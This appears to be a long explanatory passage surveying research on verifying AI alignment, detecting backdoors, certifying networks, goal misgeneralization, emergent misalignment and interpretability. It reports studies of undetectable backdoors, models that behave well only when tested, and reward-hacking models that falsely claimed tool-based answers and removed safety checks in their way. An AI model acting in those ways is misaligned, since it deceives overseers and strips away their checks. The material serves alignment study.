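The hardness results concern the worst case. If most computer scientists are right about NP, no method can quickly find the smallest change for every network, but one may exist for the networks people actually train. The proofs use networks built to encode hard problems, and training may produce networks whose structure makes the task much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Some software can already verify properties of certain networks. Bassan and colleagues note that such software could find the smallest set of inputs that settles every answer, with a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs.

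A computer's ability to answer a query quickly also doesn't mean that a person can understand the model. A computer could find the smallest change that would alter the linear digit reader's answer almost instantly, but the model's 7,850 weights would be no easier to read. All four queries concern how inputs affect outputs, not what a unit inside a network represents or what a model is trying to achieve. Someone could find the smallest set of pixels that would change the maze agent's next move and still not know whether it was seeking doors or red things, because the pixels that show a red door show both.

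## Whether alignment can be verified by testing or by inspecting weights

Knowing which pixels would change the maze agent's next move doesn't reveal whether it values doors or redness. A tester could check this more directly, for example by offering it a choice between a blue door and a red key. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) works out when a short list of such choices can prove that an agent is aligned. It compares the list to a driving test, because a person could give the same questions to any agent.

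### A test with a proof behind it

Brown and colleagues consider a robot that moves between the states of some environment. A human's reward function R gives each state a value. V\*(s) is the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is what the robot's own policy can expect, again by the human's reward function. The robot is ε-aligned if

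V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

If ε is 0, the alignment is exact, and the robot does as well as possible by the human's standard wherever it starts. This definition compares the robot's behaviour directly with what the human wants, so it covers outer and inner alignment together. It doesn't depend on the robot's reasons, so a robot with strange values that always acted well would count as aligned.

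To check the definition by observation, a tester would have to watch the robot in every state. Brown and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the robot is rational, meaning it has its own reward function and takes only the actions that are best by that function. They also assume that the human's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, which the tester knows. The human's values are then a list of weights, w, and the robot's are another list, w′.

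Suppose a household robot can clean three rooms, water two plants, or do one of each. Counting rooms first and plants second, its options are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The human's weights are (1, 2), so the options are worth 3, 4 and 3, and the robot should water the plants. A robot with weights (u, v) values the same options at 3u, 2v and u + v. It will water the plants if

2v > 3u and v > u

where the second condition is a simpler form of 2v > u + v. A robot with weights (1, 3) values the options at 3, 6 and 4, so it passes. A robot with weights (1, 1) values them at 3, 2 and 2, so it cleans three rooms and fails.

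To pass, a robot only has to make the same choice as the human. The robot that passes values a plant at three rooms, while the human values it at two. The inequalities must be strict, because a robot with weights (2, 3) would value the first two options equally and might choose either. A robot with weights (0, 0) would value all the options equally.

The same method works for long sequences of actions. Let Φ(s, a) be the list of feature totals to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. As before, later features count for less. The value of that course of action to the robot is the weighted sum w′ · Φ(s, a). For every state s, every action a that is best for the human and every action b that isn't, the test requires

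w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

If all these inequalities hold, the robot can't gain by its own standard from any single departure from the human's best policy. By a standard theorem, a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal, so the human's best policy is also best for the robot. Every action the human would reject is strictly worse for the robot too, so a rational robot will never take it.

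The tester calculates the lists Φ once, from the human's policy, without working out what any particular robot would do. The tester can usually drop many of the inequalities because they follow from others. The test is a little too strict when two actions are equally good for the human, because a robot that always took one of them but rated the other lower could fail despite behaving perfectly.

The tester doesn't need to see w′ either. With k features, the tester can calculate the weights by asking for the robot's reward in at most k suitable states, since each answer gives a linear equation. The tester can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers, and each answer gives one inequality. The proof requires a simple reward function but doesn't require a simple model, so the robot's policy could be a network that nobody can read.

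### What a sample of actions can't prove

If the tester can't assume the robot is rational and can only watch what it does, exact verification is impossible. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that chooses its actions at random. If one of four actions is right in a certain state, the robot has about a one in a million chance of picking it ten times in a row. It could pass a test of any finite length this way, so no finite sample of actions can rule out a misaligned robot.

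The random robot is easy to catch in practice, but a robot that rarely misbehaves is hard to catch. A robot that takes a harmful action one time in a million would pass a test of 1,000 questions 99.9 per cent of the time. This differs from the problem in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, where two models behave identically throughout the evaluation, because here the robot may misbehave in the same state that the tester is examining. The problem would disappear if the tester could see the probability of each action in every state and there were finitely many states.

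If a robot is rational, a tester can predict its behaviour from its values. But a robot that passes a test in one environment can fail in another. Suppose a human gives each cleaned room a weight of 1 and each watered plant a weight of 2, while the robot gives them weights of 1 and 3. If the choice were between cleaning five rooms and watering two plants, the human would prefer the rooms, by 5 to 4, and the robot would prefer the plants, by 6 to 5.

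Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify, to within a chosen error, that a rational robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

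Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In one environment the gamble has a 55 per cent chance of success, and the robot should stay. In the other it has a 65 per cent chance, and the robot should gamble. A rational robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. If the robot's values are this close to the human's in every state, it can only slightly overrate its own plans and underrate better ones, so it can't lose much in any environment.

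This theorem holds even if the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. But the robot must answer each of the two queries with a complete policy, so in a world with a million states it would have to make about two million choices. The tester must also be able to build any environment, including one where the robot could gamble on the worst possible outcome. This would be safe only in a simulation, and the robot would have to behave there as it would in reality.

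### How the tests performed

One experiment used an island drawn as a grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on ordinary ground, and −50 for each step in the water. Two questions were enough to verify any rational robot with a reward based on those three features: whether it would rather go to the goal than wander about, and whether it would rather walk on ground than in water.

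Brown and colleagues then tried their tests on robots with random reward weights in random grids. Tests based on the robot's weights or preferences made no mistakes. Tests based only on the robot's actions in selected states were less reliable and sometimes passed misaligned robots. One of these, which used the states where a bad action would lose the most reward, needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated.

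The last experiments used a driving simulator and didn't give the tester the human's weights. A program asked a simulated human to compare pairs of routes and turned the answers into a test. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons. The researchers checked these classifications by whether each robot agreed with the simulated human on a much longer list of comparisons, so they didn't test how the robots would drive.

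They also ran a small pilot study in which they answered the questions themselves. The best accuracy was 72 per cent, on a set of robots that they had tried to divide evenly between aligned and misaligned. They counted a robot as aligned if its best route looked reasonable. They concede that this criterion is hard to justify, because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver rarely gets into.

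### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, and Brown and colleagues consider the biggest to be that the features are known and shared. If a tester's list of features included doors but not colours, a maze agent that valued redness could pass every question about red doors. They reply that features can be as complicated as necessary, and that a network could learn them as long as the final step is a weighted sum. That makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the model becomes opaque again because the tester would know the weight on each feature without knowing what the feature meant.

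The proof assumes rationality, which excludes some of the worst cases, such as a robot that tells the tester it prefers one thing and then does another, or a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The proof therefore can't show whether a model is deceptive.

The tester must also know what the human wants. If a hospital had tested the health software against a reward function based on costs, the software could have passed.

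### Detecting an altered function

Inspecting the weights might reveal what a test misses. ARC studied a mathematical version of this problem in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it respond differently to certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano and colleagues define a game between an attacker, who inserts a backdoor, and a defender, who tries to detect it when the trigger arrives:

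1. The attacker picks a function f from some class, such as linear models of a certain size, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function from the class, f\*, which must differ from f at the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

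The defender sees a complete description of the function but doesn't know whether it is the original. A class is efficiently defendable if some fast method wins this game almost every time when ε is small enough.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions is efficiently defendable if it is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can nearly always learn any function in the class to high accuracy from a moderate number of labelled examples. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and trains a new function on these examples. It then runs both functions on the suspicious input and reports a backdoor if their outputs differ.

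Suppose the attacker changed one input in a million and the defender draws 10,000 examples. The chance that the sample includes a changed input is at most about 1 per cent. If it includes none, the examples match the original function, so a new function learned from them will probably give the original answer at the trigger, where the altered function does not. The defender can repeat the procedure with fresh examples and take a majority vote. The method works only when the changes are rare, because the sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss them.

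Linear threshold models can be learned efficiently from labelled examples, by a textbook argument. Each example gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a computer can quickly find weights that satisfy them all. A model with n input variables can label some sets of n + 1 points in every possible way, but no larger set. Because of this limit, weights that fit a sample much larger than n will usually label new points correctly too.

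The size of that largest set is called the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues show that the lowest possible chance of losing for a defender with unlimited computing power is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε. For a linear model with 100 inputs and an ε of one in a million, the product is about 0.0001.

This defence doesn't use the model's weights. It works because linear models are simple enough to learn again, not because their weights are readable. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that does use the model's internal structure. It follows the input through the tree and reports a backdoor if the path is unusually long. A change that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long path, and random inputs rarely get that far. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints and uniformly random yes-or-no inputs, fewer than one input in a million takes a path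 of 30 steps or more. The check takes only as long as running the tree once, but the proof covers only uniformly random inputs.

### Where inspection fails

The defence fails for general circuits, which combine many simple logical operations. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even if it can inspect the whole circuit. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but almost nothing about how it was written can be learned from its code. Relu units can carry out logical operations, so large networks can contain such circuits. Networks in general therefore aren't efficiently defendable either.

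*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that someone can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect, even in a linear model built on random features. The inspector in this proof has a harder task than ARC's defender, because it must judge the whole model without knowing which input to suspect.

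These results assume an attacker, but Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in models that learn by themselves to cooperate during training but not elsewhere. They point out that the comparison is imperfect, because the attacker in their game must be able to plant a backdoor at a random trigger, and a deceptive model need not meet that condition. Retraining is also an unsatisfying defence against such a model, because training produced the deception and might produce it again.

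However, they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though it could plausibly produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. Developers can also watch the whole of training, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit example, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger.

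### Estimating behaviour without reading the network

ARC's research programme tries to use this extra information to calculate how often a network will do something catastrophic, given its weights and a description of its likely inputs. A computer would do the calculation, and no person would have to understand the network.

A linear model's average output is the weighted sum of its average inputs, so we can calculate it without running the model. The average output of a ReLU unit is harder to calculate because it also depends on how much the input varies. For a normally distributed input with mean 0, the average output is about 0.4 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.8 when it is 2.

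*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this to whole multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The method starts from the input distribution and calculates each layer's mean, variance and further statistics from those of the previous layer. As the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, this gives an estimate without running the model. For wide networks, this estimate is more accurate than the usual one, which averages the model's outputs over many random inputs.

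The advantage could be much greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an event happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to see the event once, but only about three million to estimate the probability of each condition separately. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

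A deceptive network might contain this kind of hidden coordination, so ARC wants to break networks into simple parts that can't combine in unexpected ways. It also wants never to assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that estimates made under this rule can always be at least as good as random sampling for the same amount of computing, provided the estimator is given some advice about the trained network's structure. The conjecture would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

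The 2026 result concerns untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it and pass this record to the estimator as advice. This could avoid the problem of obfuscation, since the finished weights might no longer reveal the structure. Developers would then train the network further to reduce the estimated chance of catastrophe, but this could make the estimator unreliable, just as training a network against a lie detector can make the detector unreliable.

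Much of this is still a plan. ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example where it fully understands how to turn a network's structure into useful advice, and it regards continued failure to find one as a serious warning sign. It must also deal with real inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, which don't follow a known formula. Training has optimized the network to look good, but nobody has optimized the outside world to fool the estimator, so ARC is willing to learn about real inputs from samples.

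### Certificates for every input

An estimate is weaker than a certificate that a model behaves well on every possible input. Some certificates are easy to produce for linear models. Suppose a safety rule requires y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 to stay above 0.5 while both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The lowest value of y is 1, when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, so the rule always holds. For a linear model with a million inputs, the same check would still only require choosing the end of each input's range that makes y lowest.

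For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input breaks a simple rule of this kind is NP-complete. The problem can be hard even for a network with a single input between 0 and 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) builds narrow networks that treat the digits of one number as a list of true-or-false values and check them against a logical formula. The output reaches 0 for some input if the formula has a solution, and otherwise never falls below 0.5. Certifying that the output stays above 0 therefore means proving that the formula has no solution. For a linear model with one input, checking the two ends of the interval is enough.

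Networks that run repeatedly on their own output are even harder to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that such a network can simulate any computer program even if it is only four units wide, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether one will ever reach a forbidden state. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that verification also becomes harder when the checker knows only a range for each parameter.

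In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) generalizes from results of this kind, arguing that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three: it never certifies a misaligned model, it never rejects an aligned one, and it finishes in polynomial time. Agarwal gives two independent reasons. The first is that checking networks is computationally hard. The second is that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned model might differ from an aligned one only on inputs the verifier did not query.

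The second reason applies to testing but not to inspection, as Agarwal's example shows. A model outputs 1 when its input is greater than θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned model with θ equal to 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ equal to 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a test that uses no inputs in that range can't tell them apart. But the proof assumes that the verifier can only query the model. Anyone who could read θ, the model's single parameter, would know immediately whether the model is aligned.

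Agarwal also says developers can still verify small components completely, accept a small probability of error, or certify a limited range of inputs. In one experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. A verifier that calculated the range of possible values layer by layer certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region, but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above. The network had only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points, so its output may actually have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region.

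Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine for all such systems whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita exempts narrow systems that have stopped changing, and accepts that someone might verify one fixed general system at one moment. Agarwal likewise notes that present language models, with their limited context and numerical precision, can't run every possible program. For them, the obstacle is the time verification might take.

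Großmann emphasizes that these are all worst-case results. As with explaining decisions, particular networks may be easier to verify, and developers could choose a design with that in mind. Großmann still doubts that a very low estimated failure rate would be reassuring enough without a guarantee, because rare failures add up. A system that failed once in a billion uses would fail about once a day if people used it a billion times a day.

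## Whether a linear model can learn the wrong goal

Developers would have less to verify if training reliably gave models the right goal, but training can go wrong in two ways even when the objective is sound. The training data may fit several rules, and the model may learn one that its developers didn't want. A trained model may also make plans, and the goal of those plans may differ from the training objective. Both problems can affect neural networks, but only the first can affect linear models, because linear models can't plan.

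### Two features that always agree

Suppose a linear model predicts the reward for reaching an object in the red-door mazes. The feature x₁ is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, x₂ is 1 for a red object and 0 otherwise, and the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, every object is either a red door, worth 1, or something that is neither red nor a door, worth 0. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly. With weights (1, 0), the model predicts a reward of 1 for any door, and with (0, 1), it predicts 1 for any red object. With (3, −2), it predicts 3 for a door that isn't red but only 1 for a red door.

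The model's final weights depend on the training method. Because the two features are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If they start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that fit. If they start at (0.3, −0.1), they end at (0.7, 0.3). The model with equal weights predicts 0.5 for both a blue door, where the right answer is 1, and a red key, where the right answer is 0. Training on more examples in which the two features are equal would not correct these predictions.

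*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the solution training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the method's inductive bias, meaning its preference among solutions that fit the training data. This applies to any learning method, so a linear model can fail at inner alignment in the broad sense. But its developers could see the weight of 0.5 on redness and correct it, as with the asthma weight.

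### Mistakes that the data should have prevented

Nothing in the maze data separated doors from redness, but linear models can also go wrong when the data do separate the right rule from the wrong one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why classifiers use spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. In a standard example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A few show the reverse, but the animal's shape always gives the right answer, so a classifier that used only shape would make no mistakes.

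Nagarajan and colleagues first consider the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Gradient descent on a linear model tends towards this classifier if it runs long enough. If every cow had a shape score of exactly 1 and every camel −1, the max-margin classifier would ignore the background, however rare the exceptions to the usual backgrounds were.

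Real animals vary more than this. Suppose grass counts as 1 and sand as −1, and one cow on grass has an unclear shape that scores only 0.2 instead of 1. (The camels mirror the cows.) A classifier that used shape alone would need a weight of 5 to give this cow a score of 1. A classifier that also uses background can have smaller weights, 5/3 for shape and 2/3 for background. The unclear cow on grass then scores 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. But an unclear cow on sand would score 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier would call it a camel.

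Unclear cases are more likely to turn up among cows on grass simply because there are more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting imbalance a *geometric skew*, and prove limits on the weight of the spurious feature, w:

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Here r is the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the exceptions are few and r is 0.04, then w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a score by 2w, or at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong answer. If r is 0.95, w can't be much more than 0.05.

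Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can learn to rely on the background, because developers have to stop training at some point. If 90 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background, the first step adds 0.8 to the background weight for every 1 it adds to the shape weight. Later steps reduce the background's relative influence, but the steps get smaller as the errors do. The influence falls roughly as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. They prove that in easy tasks of this kind, linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature if both skews are absent.

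Networks have the same weakness. When the researchers copied the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one, two kinds of network relied more on the spurious feature, even though the copying left the geometry unchanged. The mistake comes from the interaction between the data and the training method, so making the model readable wouldn't prevent it but could make it easier to find.

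### Knowing when to abstain

With a linear model, people can calculate whether the training data determine the answer for a new input. If the new input is a weighted sum of training inputs, every linear model that fits the data must give the same answer, which is the same weighted sum of the training answers. Otherwise, someone could change the weights to alter the new answer without altering any of the old ones. In the maze example, adding 1 to w₁ and subtracting 1 from w₂ leaves the prediction for a red door unchanged but raises the prediction for a blue door by 1, so the model should abstain on blue doors.

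*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a predictor that answers only when all the models that fit the training data agree, and otherwise replies "don't know". The paper applies it to translating questions about American geography into database queries, assuming that each word or pair of words adds fixed pieces to the query. A system that has seen "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa" can then work out the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting the pieces for "cities in Iowa" from those for "cities in Ohio" and adding those for "area of Iowa".

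Khani and colleagues trained the predictor on 600 questions and tested it on 280. It produced a complete query for 59 per cent of the test questions, and all of these queries were right. The best system of the time achieved 91.1 per cent on both precision and recall, but it offered no guarantee for any particular answer. The same calculation can be used to choose which new examples to label. Khani and colleagues needed only half as many labels when they skipped inputs whose answers the data already determined. A developer of the maze model would learn from this calculation to ask about a blue door or a red key.

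The guarantee requires that the true rule belong to the family of models under consideration and that the labels be mostly correct. It also covers only inner alignment. It would not have helped with the health software, because models trained on costs could all make the same cost predictions and still fail to identify ill patients.

Deep networks have no such simple test. Khani and colleagues can check unanimity with just two suitably chosen models because any mixture of two linear models that fit the data also fits it. A mixture of two networks that fit the data may not. For example, swapping the two intermediate units in the hand-made network for "if p then q, otherwise r" doesn't change the function it computes. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions produces a network that outputs yes only when q and r are both true, whatever p is.

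Large networks can fit the same training examples and disagree on every other input, so even a computer that could check every network that fits the examples would have to abstain on every new input. Developers can instead train a few networks and compare them, but agreement among those few is weak evidence that they are right if training tends to produce the same mistake each time.

### Why a weighted sum cannot plan

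A planner has to compare possible courses of action, and a linear model can't do even a simple version of this. Suppose a model must output the length of the shorter of two routes. The answer is 1 whether the routes are 1 and 3 kilometres long or 3 and 1. A linear model that gets both cases right must also output 1 for two routes of 2 kilometres, where the correct answer is 2, because its output for the average of two inputs is the average of its outputs for those inputs. Adding a threshold to its output would let it identify the shorter of two routes, but not determine whether one route is shorter than both of two others.

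A programmer can put a linear model inside a planner. For example, a chess program can search through moves and score each position with a weighted sum. The search is ordinary code, and the objective is a list of weights. The concern about neural networks is that training could produce a search and an objective that nobody wrote.

Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model of when this becomes likely. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend and must prepare the model for N different situations. It can spend some of them, f(x), on building a model that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. The rest go on preparing responses in advance, and the situations have to share them. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes

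(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) were x² and P were 1,000, the best x would be 5 for ten situations and 20 for forty. More varied tasks therefore favour models that do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to keep AI systems to narrow tasks, as Drexler recommends. The type of model also matters, since a table that stores a separate answer for every input never searches, however good its answers are.

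### Learned optimizers in small transformers

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems than existed then. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found a rudimentary kind in very small transformers. They removed the usual nonlinear step from the attention layers, where a transformer combines the items in its input.

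Each input was a list of example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that followed some linear rule, plus a new x whose y the layer had to predict. The rule changed from one list to the next, so the layer's fixed weights couldn't store it. One way to make the prediction is to start a linear model at zero and take one step of gradient descent on the examples, which gives

prediction = (η / N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size and N is now the number of examples. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 + 8) × x, or 2x. If they are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same formula gives 3x. An attention layer can compute this sum because it multiplies parts of its input together.

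Von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, then trained a layer to see whether training would produce them. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions nearly matched those of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones in the proof. The layer and gradient descent also performed equally well when the inputs were larger than in training. Models with five layers did better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent and matched an improved version of it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to transformers that predict the next item in a sequence, proposing that they build a temporary model of each sequence as they process it.

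Although these layers lack the usual nonlinearity, they are not linear models. Doubling x with the examples fixed doubles the prediction, but doubling every number in the list multiplies the prediction by eight.

The layer's inner objective was harmless because it was only to reduce prediction error on the examples in its input. The experiments covered only small transformers and simple regression problems. They show that ordinary training can produce an optimizer that nobody programmed, but they are far from showing that it produces one that plans to affect the outside world.

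### Agents that competently did the wrong thing

An agent can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it plans. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

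In a test similar to the red-door example, an agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. The mistakes in these experiments were consistent across training runs with different random starting points, so developers would not have discovered the error by comparing several such agents.

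A failure of this kind can be hard to detect from scores alone. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent collected 59.13 per cent of the randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent collected nearly as many, 55.50 per cent. The ordinary agent was mostly running into coins on its way to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in other settings. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. Its skill at following made the outcome worse than doing nothing, which would have scored about zero. When they turned its view upside down instead, it just got stuck. In another test, they gave a language model ten worked algebra examples in which the model asks for the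 values of two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. But including some exceptions in the data may not be enough, as with the cows and camels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for collecting apples, but could also pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. After training in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training in episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

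A linear policy could make the CoinRun mistake too, if its inputs included both the direction of the coin and the direction of the end wall. Its developers could then compare the weights on those two inputs. The actual CoinRun agent received only pixels, so it had no single weight for "go right" to inspect.

### Narrow training that spreads

As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly when asked questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*.

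Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. They tested each copy on 44 general prompts, and only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, although the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad answers to copy.

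The same kind of ambiguity as in the red doors example may be part of the explanation. Bad car advice fits the rule "give bad advice about cars" and also the rule "behave like a malicious character". According to Wang and colleagues, a model probably learns many such characters from its original training text, and strengthening one of them can make the bad answers more likely. They found an internal feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

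Later experiments support this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a set of persona-related directions from a network's activations throughout the extra training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four openly available models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single features. They traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

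It is less clear why training favours the broad rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned risky financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful improvement. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more it misbehaved in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still calls the reason for such broad generalization an open question.

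A linear model can't generalize in quite this way. It can put weight on the wrong input, but only among the inputs that people gave it. A network can connect a narrow task to any concept from its earlier training, including ones its developers never considered.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Such misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent with only 120 examples of secure code, though some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

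Most of these experiments use deliberately bad data, so they may exaggerate the risk in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues saw almost no misalignment after training on flawed answers written by people, as long as the model remained coherent. But Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused some.

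Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment, since developers can cause it by accident. Wang and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks because its grader didn't detect altered tests. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, as did a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. But both models more often claimed to have answers that required tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of their task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "highly generalizable". In these two models it spread to deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to the open malice that followed training on bad advice.

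Checking the training data may not reveal that it can make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

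## How much of a present-day network can be read

Developers who can't rely on checking the training data have good reason to examine the model itself. They can read much more of a large network than they could in 2023, though researchers disagree widely about how much.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways to read a network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In concept-based work, they start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the part of the network that represents it. Reverse engineering is slower but can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, a small transformer trained to do clock arithmetic had learned to use Fourier transforms, a method based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

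### More features than neurons

The natural parts to start with are neurons, the individual units such as h₁ and h₂ in the small network for "if p then q, otherwise r". But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers, are often polysemantic too.

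The leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, but it can represent more if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in models small enough to understand fully.

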